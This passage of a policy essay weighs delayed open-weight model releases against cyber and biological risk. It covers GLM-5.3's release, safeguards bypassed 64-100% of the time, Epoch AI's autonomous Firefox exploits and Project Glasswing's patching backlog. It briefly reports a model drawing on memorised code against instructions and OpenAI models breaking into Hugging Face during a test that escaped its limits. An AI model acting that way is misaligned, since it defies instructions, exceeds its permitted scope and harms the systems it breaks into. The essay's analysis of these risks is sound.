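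OpenAI contributed to defence by building a detector that recognised about 95% of the text written by the largest version of GPT-2. It warned that the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 1,000, and the detector also correctly identifies 95% of human posts. It would catch 950 of the GPT-2 posts but wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI published the detector with the model even though it knew people could also use it to practise evading detection.

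Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest model and would publish it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. His model was also weaker than the original. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and it noted that nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Anyone could download their version for the last 75 days of OpenAI's delay.

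By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay may have worked, but the evidence is equally consistent with GPT-2 never having been much use to fraudsters, who could already write their own lies easily.

The nine months mostly produced knowledge about the risk. OpenAI could measure how much more convincing each version was than the last, and it published the results, a benefit that a single release cannot give. However, readers were about as easy to fool in November as in February. They had no equivalent of a software patch, and the detector was a modest substitute.

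### Eleven days in August

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and made every improvement through further training. In its *GLM-5.3* model card, the company writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but the model's skill at turning them into attacks went beyond what the company had planned, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

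Z.ai's own measurements fit that account. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of the American models in the comparison. The task is to produce an input that triggers one of these flaws, as the Italian technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026), so CyberGym doesn't measure the discovery of new ones. The gain in exploitation was much larger. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour budget, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

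Accounts differ on who could use the model during the delay. Axios described a programme open only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's article, written while the weights were still private, listed subscriptions from $18 a month and a price for programming access. The two accounts would both be right if access came in the order Tse and colleagues gave, with partners first and broader hosted access second. In that case, ordinary customers could use the model for part of the delay, while only the weights remained private.

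Z.ai also offered to help defenders by opening OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and a programme through which maintainers of open-source software could request a scan. The company wrote that the open world "must also have an open shield," but conceded in the same post that it could not control how people used or altered the model once the weights were out.

The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, according to a second noze post, also called *GLM-5.3*. Outsiders can't easily tell what the extra testing changed. The model card gives benchmark scores, the methods Z.ai used to obtain them and instructions for running the model, but it describes no safeguard that Z.ai added or strengthened during the eleven days. OpenAI, by contrast, had published what it learned from each step of the GPT-2 release.

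The licence does contain one new control, which requires companies with revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but a criminal running a private copy can ignore it.

By 2 September, people had downloaded the full GLM-5.3 model 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times. They had also begun to publish compressed copies for cheaper machines. The download counts don't show how many people used the models, since one laboratory may download the same file many times.

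### The ledger of unfixed flaws

Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws in other people's software at the same time as the announcement. When noze read it on 18 August, the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high. It had disclosed 53, and the other 2,383 (98%) were still under embargo.

The total is limited evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do. Axios reported that Z.ai credited its GLM models in general, so earlier ones may have found some of the flaws. People also did much of the work. The company Clouditera Security had submitted 1,364 of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University had submitted another 325. noze attributes the figures to a coordinated disclosure programme rather than to a model.

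The release works against the embargo. Under an ordinary embargo, an attacker has to find the flaw without help from the finder. Z.ai kept the descriptions of the flaws secret but then published a tool of the kind that had found them, so anyone who points GLM-5.3 at one of the 269 projects might find the same flaws again. Nobody has measured how likely that is. If each flaw had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being found again before its patch arrived, outsiders would rediscover about 24 flaws, about 11 of them serious.

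The table illustrates how far apart the two schedules might have been. Because noze's account of the ledger gives neither the dates of the reports nor a disclosure deadline, the table assumes that Z.ai reported every flaw on the day of the announcement and gave the makers ninety days, as Project Zero does.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days left of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model; assumed date of all reports | 90 |
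| 25 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 79 |
| 28 August | Date Z.ai had promised for the weights | 76 |
| 17 September | First day covered by Epoch AI's Firefox test | 56 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its analysis of the model | 44 |
| 12 November | Assumed disclosure deadline | 0 |

The makers still had 79 days to finish their patches when Z.ai released the weights, and would have had 76 on the date Z.ai had promised. Some reports probably went out earlier than the table assumes, but Z.ai would have had to send a report by 27 May for a ninety-day embargo to end before the weights came out. A maker that used its full ninety days from August would have released its patch on 12 November, and under Project Zero's current rule its customers would have had until 12 December to install it.

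Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks because it wanted to test the model and improve its safeguards, and that may be enough time for a round of testing. It did not present the delay as time for patching, so it did not break a promise to the makers. But the delay and the embargo on the flaws protected the same 269 projects, and Z.ai ended the delay with almost all of the embargo remaining. A developer that keeps a ledger like this one already has a list of repairs to wait for.

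### How well did the safeguards hold?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious users can do, and add that defenders can also benefit from the model.

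Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains from a finding that open weights are dangerous. But an outside test supports the same conclusion. The security company Irregular ran the published weights through thirteen simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

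Better refusals would have offered limited protection because fine-tuning can undo them. They might still have slowed down people without the skill to retrain a model, which seems a reasonable aim for a two-week delay. If that was Z.ai's aim, these results suggest that it didn't succeed.

In a test separate from the attack scenarios, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which made the planted changes easy to spot. The model reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare against, so tests of this kind may overstate how well a model discovers flaws.

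### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

The most concrete demonstration came at the end of October from the research group Epoch AI, which tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox's patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and users receiving it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the team gave the model only information that was public on the day each Firefox version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page.

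Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements rather than labeling them, which would help attackers, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). The researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work on its own. It identified the changes that mattered for security and chose which flaws to combine.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12. An attacker could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the login cookies that keep a browser signed in to a website.

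In one case the model started from a fix for a memory error and worked out how to read and change Firefox's memory. The browser's other protections still blocked the attack, so the model diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. Against the newest versions it needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October, two days before Epoch AI released its full report. Coordinated disclosure worked as intended for that flaw, but it could not limit the model's ability to attack the next version.

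The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic copy of the environment, and only about $6,000 of that went to the six successes. A criminal group starting from nothing would also pay for some failures, but it would pay for the preparation only once. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

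In June, Xiao and colleagues had used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, to turn Firefox fixes into attacks on one component of the browser. Four months later, a model that anyone could download was getting through the browser's other protections as well. That four-month gap is shorter than the usual lag of six to seven months that Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but the two Firefox tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

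Publishing the weights contributed less to this result than it first appears. The researchers paid for hosted access rather than running their own copy, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused a request or interrupted the work. They had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and monitored its service no better, the researchers could still have used that service to carry out the same attacks.

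Once the weights are published, Z.ai can still block such work on its own service, but an attacker can move to another provider or a private machine.

A longer delay in August would not have protected these versions of Firefox either. The fixes that GLM-5.3 exploited belonged to releases from September and October, so nobody could have dealt with them before the weights came out. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them to users faster, and avoid publishing together fixes that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to exploit the fixes.

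### The October disclosures

In October, developers and researchers announced an unusual number of critical flaws, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, where companies store and build their code. People began to call the month "Black October". According to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions.

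There is little evidence that Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights in August led to damage in October. People who disclose flaws usually want them fixed, and a month with many disclosures also has many patches. Defenders had been searching for flaws with powerful closed models since April. Anthropic's terms allow at most 90 plus 45 days before disclosure, so a flaw reported on 1 June becomes public by 14 October. People may therefore have found some of the flaws announced in October before GLM-5.3 existed, and announced them when the embargoes ended.

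Attacks would be better evidence than disclosures, but they are hard to trace to a model. A person who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no record with Z.ai, and a finished exploit may not show which model wrote it. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies lost large sums to hackers long before any of these models existed, so the Binance incident is weak evidence about AI. Attackers had also started to use open tools before the release. According to Axios, the security company Dream reported in the week of Z.ai's announcement that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

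The release can explain why many thousands of people now have a model that builds working attacks, and why no company can take it away from them. It may also have contributed to the events of October, but to show that it did, investigators would need more specific evidence, such as a copy of the model on an attacker's computer, or a series of attacks after 25 August on flaws that were still under embargo in Z.ai's ledger.

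### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, prominent people described what would happen if everyone could get hold of such a model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had now crossed the same threshold of capability. More than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that more security incidents would have followed, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden jump.

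Lambert later collected the warnings behind this argument. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to learn of unknown flaws in essentially all software, and predicted chaos. In August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

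Lambert usefully treats these warnings as predictions that events can test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* provides some evidence for this argument from an earlier model. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 exploitation tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about twenty times on average. But Kimi K3 is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, because in Z.ai's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

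At the end of October, Lambert returned to the subject, largely standing by the argument but "nervous about it". Lambert, who claims no expertise in security, now thought that "fine" had needed a definition and that some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. The word might still suit readers who already expected trouble, but Lambert thought it would lead others to underestimate a change that would force the whole industry to work differently with software, at considerable cost. In Lambert's view, the situation could easily go from technology companies having to work extra hard to public infrastructure going down. Lambert warned that the chaos, so far confined to organisations that run large digital products, could spread.

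Lambert noted that a working exploit is one of several steps in the Firefox attack. The attacker also has to put up a web page and get people to visit it. This helps explain why a frightening demonstration need not lead to a wave of thefts, but these extra steps are a fairly low barrier for criminals who already send phishing links by the million.

The larger weakness in the argument is that defenders had twenty weeks to prepare between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August. In that time, according to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders in Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla also shortened its release cycle. If the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release were calm, part of the reason may be that Anthropic had held Mythos back. A calm September therefore cannot show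 that an open release in April would have been harmless. It also cannot show that such a release would have caused harm, because nobody knows how many of those 10,000 flaws an attacker would have found and used.

A month or two is also a short time to look for harm, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Someone who stole login cookies through a page like Epoch AI's would have good reason to hide the theft.

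Lambert also believes that open models help keep attack and defence in balance, and there is at least one good example. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that had escaped its limits. Safeguards blocked the leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Defenders do need models they can run without a supplier's permission. But Hugging Face managed with the older model, which was already public, so its experience supports open weights in general more than it supports publishing GLM-5.3 after eleven days.

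## What can be repaired while the weights are held back?

While a developer keeps a model's weights private, other people can repair the systems the model could help attack. The developer can also change the model or find out how dangerous it would be without its safeguards. The best evidence on outside repairs comes from Project Glasswing, the early-access programme that Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

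Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so Glasswing is not a release delay. The company expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then. A developer that planned to publish its weights would be asking defenders to do the same work.

### Who got early access

According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorgan Chase, several security companies and the foundation itself. About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from 15 countries and industries such as power, healthcare and communications, but Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional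 Groups* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May most of the partners had already found hundreds of serious flaws each in their own software, and the total had passed 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

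Outsiders can't check most of this repair work. Companies like Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without telling anyone, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026). But Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes running totals for that work.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Suppose the dental booking program lets patients upload photographs, and resizes them with a free open-source library that one volunteer maintains. A model scans the library and flags a possible flaw: a damaged photograph could give an attacker control of the computer. The finding may be wrong, so somebody has to test it. If the flaw is real, the volunteer has to write a fix, check that ordinary photographs still work, and release a new version. The booking company then has to notice the new version, test its program with it, and send an update to three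 hundred clinics, which each have to install it.

A capable model greatly speeds up the search for vulnerabilities and can draft the fix, but the remaining steps still depend on people who have other work to do.

Anthropic sends suspected flaws to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says this human review limits the speed of the whole process. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws and judged 6,009 real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

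The table compares these totals with those from May. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May totals on a public security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
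| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch everything already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual time should be shorter, because some reports describe harmless mistakes that need no patch.

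Some of the early lag was normal. In May, Anthropic noted that most reports were still within the usual 90 days and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report more slowly. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The true average is probably longer, because only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had a patch by then, and an average taken so early would leave out the flaws that take longest to fix.

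Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects fix theirs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on a weaker model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers owning the code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outsiders.

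Even a finished patch may not reach the people who need it. Many projects support several released versions at once, so somebody has to adapt each fix to the older ones, which is called backporting. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Looking for these gaps has gone from very hard to very easy, which also helps attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy, like the Epoch AI researchers, concludes that maintainers need to release fixes faster.

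Installation may be the slowest step. The programmer who blogs as jyn argued in September that writing fixes is no longer the hard part, because installing them on critical systems often requires a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage. A patched version of Linux does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. jyn wants governments to require repairs and pay for them, especially at hospitals and in local government, which are unlikely to find the money elsewhere.

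Organisations can improve their security without waiting for a particular patch. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and full logs so that staff can spot a break-in. Like the guard beside the Mifare card reader, these measures also help against undiscovered flaws.

### A dispute over the totals

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, considers the open-source results a failure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. He writes that Anthropic recorded almost 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes between early September and November.

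The figure of 217 comes from a status label in Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings one by one. The dashboard gave 629 patched flaws on the same date, and KIberblick found that the 217 were only those of the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had noted a dashboard total of 421 in September, so by the dashboard's count maintainers had patched another 208 flaws by November, rather than 15. Most of the 37,966 findings have never reached a maintainer, so that total is a poor basis for judging how fast maintainers work.

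Garrity's doubts about quality are better supported. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the roughly one-sixth of findings that outside firms have reviewed. It also includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. A finding that waits months for review may therefore be out of date when it reaches the maintainer, and an attacker could have found the flaw in the meantime.

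In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This avoids the shortage of reviewers by moving their work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, with no embargo, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

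VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which Garrity takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would be just as low if software makers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier instead objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this objection. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, the kind of code the Megamos researchers used to prove later what they had written. When the embargo on a flaw ends, outsiders can check the published details against the hash. However, the ledger has only 7,349 entries, so outsiders cannot check the other 30,000 or so findings this way.

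### How long would the repairs take?

In June 2026 Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, estimated that open-weight models would catch up in seven to ten months and that about eighteen hard months would follow. If the hard months end when defenders have caught up on repairs, the repairs take 25 to 28 months in total, and about a third of that time comes before open-weight models catch up.

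The head start was probably shorter than that. Britain's AISI reported in July that the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by four to seven months in its tests of hacking skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August after a short period of partner testing, could already build complete attacks, as Mythos Preview could in April. Clinton's colleague Jack Clark was further off in April, when he expected Chinese open models with Mythos's abilities within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026).

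The eighteen-month figure is a forecast that nobody can test yet, but the repair figures make it look plausible. Around the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out, maintainers had patched 421 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and many users would still have had to install the patches. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

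Defenders and governments can still affect how hard those months will be. Another hundred people checking reports would shorten the queue, and so would a power company replacing its oldest servers. A longer delay would give defenders and governments more time, but not the staff or money.

### Why biology takes longer

Software makers can send a repair over the internet, but protection against a dangerous virus may require a laboratory, clinical trials, a factory and millions of injections. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. Eleven months was exceptionally fast, and vaccine makers could draw on years of earlier work on related viruses. Most people in the world then waited many more months for a first dose.

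A vaccine maker also has to know which disease to prepare for. Early access to Mythos Preview gave Mozilla 271 bugs to fix. A health agency with early access to a model skilled in biology might learn of more ways to cause an outbreak, but it could not block them one by one. Better ventilation and stockpiles of protective masks would help against many airborne diseases at once, but they also take a long time to buy and install.

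Updating the programs that screen DNA orders is the closest equivalent to a software patch, because a company can do it quickly. Even so, the repair that Microsoft's researchers organised took ten months, and it dealt with one weakness in programs that many DNA makers already used. A better program won't help a company that doesn't screen its orders until somebody persuades or requires it to start.

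A release delay of a few months might therefore be long enough to test screening programs against a new model and improve them, but it would be too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. A developer worried about biological risks has more reason to change the model itself or keep its weights private.

### Who gets the head start?

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) objects that restricting an OpenAI model to vetted defenders lets large companies protect themselves while small projects wait. The vetted defenders include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which can examine their own code first. The open-source projects that such companies rely on don't have corporate security budgets, and their maintainers are left to deal with whatever other people's tools discover.

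The Linux Foundation presents Glasswing as a way to give maintainers the advanced tools they lack. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security initiatives through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers can benefit without being partners, because Anthropic itself scans more than a thousand open-source projects. A fix to a shared library can protect every company that uses it, including small ones.

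This is a fair answer for finding flaws but a weaker one for repairing them, because credits pay for model use and the shortage is of people. If the $4 million in donations were split equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, each would get less than $6,000, enough for a week or two of a programmer's work.

The dental booking company could miss out altogether. It is too small to be an obvious partner, and Anthropic can't scan its code because the company keeps it private. The company could pay for a publicly available model and search the code itself, as the Claude Security customers did, but somebody there would first have to realise that it should.

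If a developer gave every small company the strongest model on the first day, some attackers would get it too, because they can register small companies. The developer can reduce the unfairness by widening hosted access in steps and paying for repairs at projects that many others depend on, but it can't remove the unfairness completely without giving up the head start.

### Do defenders need the weights themselves?

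In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restricting access mostly hurts defenders. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He adds that defenders are losing at present, which gives them a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means, so they have less to gain from a new tool.

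NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) makes a similar case on behalf of 25 companies and other organisations. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It adds that closed models concentrate risk in a few suppliers, and that outsiders may not see when those models fail.

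These arguments support wide access more strongly than they support publishing weights, because defenders can look for flaws with a hosted model of the same ability. NVIDIA, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation all signed the letter, and as launch partners in Glasswing they already had hosted access to a model stronger than any open-weight one. Several signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips that run them.

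Saxe himself gives the strongest reason to keep a capable model hosted. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he writes that attackers who used hosted models risked exposure because the host kept records of their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could run it privately. He concludes that defenders should get the strongest hosted models as quickly as possible, even if some attackers get access too.

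He wants American companies to publish more weights mainly for political reasons. If they don't, he expects much of the democratic world to depend on models under indirect Chinese control, some of which would be running commands on important servers. He considers that danger much greater than the extra help attackers would get from published weights. Readers who agree with him about defence may still disagree about this, because the comparison depends on how likely Chinese models are to have hidden weaknesses and whether buyers would switch to American ones.

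Hosted access is a poor substitute for open weights in some jobs. A hospital may be forbidden to send its records to a supplier, and Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate its own break-in. A developer can meet part of this need without releasing the weights. Thinking Machines suggests letting vetted defenders fine-tune a hosted model to detect attacks, and letting vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings. It notes that the winners of an American government contest for automated software repair had fine-tuned a model to do the repairs. A host could also let its model answer more requests from verified security staff, as Anthropic has begun to do. These measures don't help defenders who have to work offline or who don't trust the host.

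### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Before training a model, a developer can remove documents from the training text that would help someone make a biological weapon. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered text. They used a list of terms to pick out documents for a closer look, and a small AI classifier to help decide which ones to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required for training.

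The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. By their measure, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models treated with earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training.

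The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, and Thinking Machines considers the method promising but unproven because a more capable model might work out the missing facts by general reasoning. Dangerous and ordinary knowledge can also be hard to separate, and a filter that removes too much could make the model less useful to vaccine developers.

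Filtering training data is better suited to biology than to hacking. Much biological knowledge consists of the results of particular experiments, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends more on reading code and reasoning about what it will do, skills that programmers also want from a model. A developer that filtered out all the text relevant to hacking might produce a model that is bad at programming.

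Filtering is also hard to fit into a release delay, because the model has already been trained on the documents by then. If a test shortly before release finds too much knowledge of viruses, the developer can try to suppress it, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did better than models treated that way. Filtering the text and training again from the beginning is more reliable, but it could take months and repeat much of the original cost.

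A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore decide before training starts what to leave out of the training data. It could also train one model on filtered text for publication and another on the full text for vetted biologists to use through hosted access. Training both would be expensive for the largest models, although the developer could collect and clean the data for both together.

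### Testing the worst case

OpenAI used a delay in 2025 to find out what others might modify its gpt-oss models to do. On 11 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not publish the weights the following week as planned because it needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the central test OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning can undo refusals, so testing the model with its refusals intact would have revealed little about the published version. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then tested the altered models. They still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger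 in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Thinking Machines tested compliant versions of Inkling to see what the model could already do once it stopped refusing. This test was narrower than OpenAI's, which also involved training a model for skill and so came closer to showing what a well-funded attacker might achieve. The compliant versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, covering weapons and hacking, the treatment of vulnerable users, and attempts by the model to deceive its operators. They found no ability that would meaningfully add to the risk already posed by open models.

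When every developer relies on comparisons with existing models, small increases in dangerous capability can add up. Suppose each new model is allowed to be 5% more capable at some dangerous task than the best one already published. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% more capable than the one at the start. Thinking Machines acknowledges part of the problem. It calls a finding that a model adds nothing new "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

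The result of a worst-case test also depends on the methods and budget of the people who run it. Someone may find a better way to train the same weights next year, or connect them to tools that don't exist yet. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

These tests fit into a short delay more easily than outside repairs do, because the developer controls the model and can employ the testers. But the tests don't make anybody's software safer. OpenAI's 25 days were useful because the company needed information. The maintainers in the Glasswing figures would have needed far longer to make repairs.

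### What monitored use can reveal

A developer can learn more by opening the hosted model to the public before it publishes the weights. It can see what harmful requests people make, how they try to get around refusals, and which uses its testers did not anticipate. It may also find that its safeguards block legitimate work, such as investigating a break-in. If it offers hosted fine-tuning, it can also see what people want to train the model to do.

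The people a host most needs to learn about have good reason to stay away. Saxe's point about records applies here, since careful criminals will not show a host their targets if they can have a private copy of the model in two months. Suppose 200 groups would use a model for break-ins and 190 of them wait for the weights. A host that caught the other ten would have seen only a twentieth of the groups that eventually misuse the model. Seeing little misuse during hosted access is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe.

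Safeguards on a hosted model make some of its dangers hard to see. When the model refuses a request, the host learns what the user wanted but not what the user could have done with an answer. Some misuse becomes practical only when somebody removes the refusals or runs thousands of copies without a host to limit them. Worst-case fine-tuning can show what the model could do in those conditions, but not how many people would use it that way.

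Monitoring also depends on the host noticing misuse. Epoch AI researchers built attacks on Firefox through paid access to hosted models, and no provider stopped them. A developer that reports no misuse should explain what it looked for and ask outsiders to attempt some realistic misuse to see whether its staff notice.

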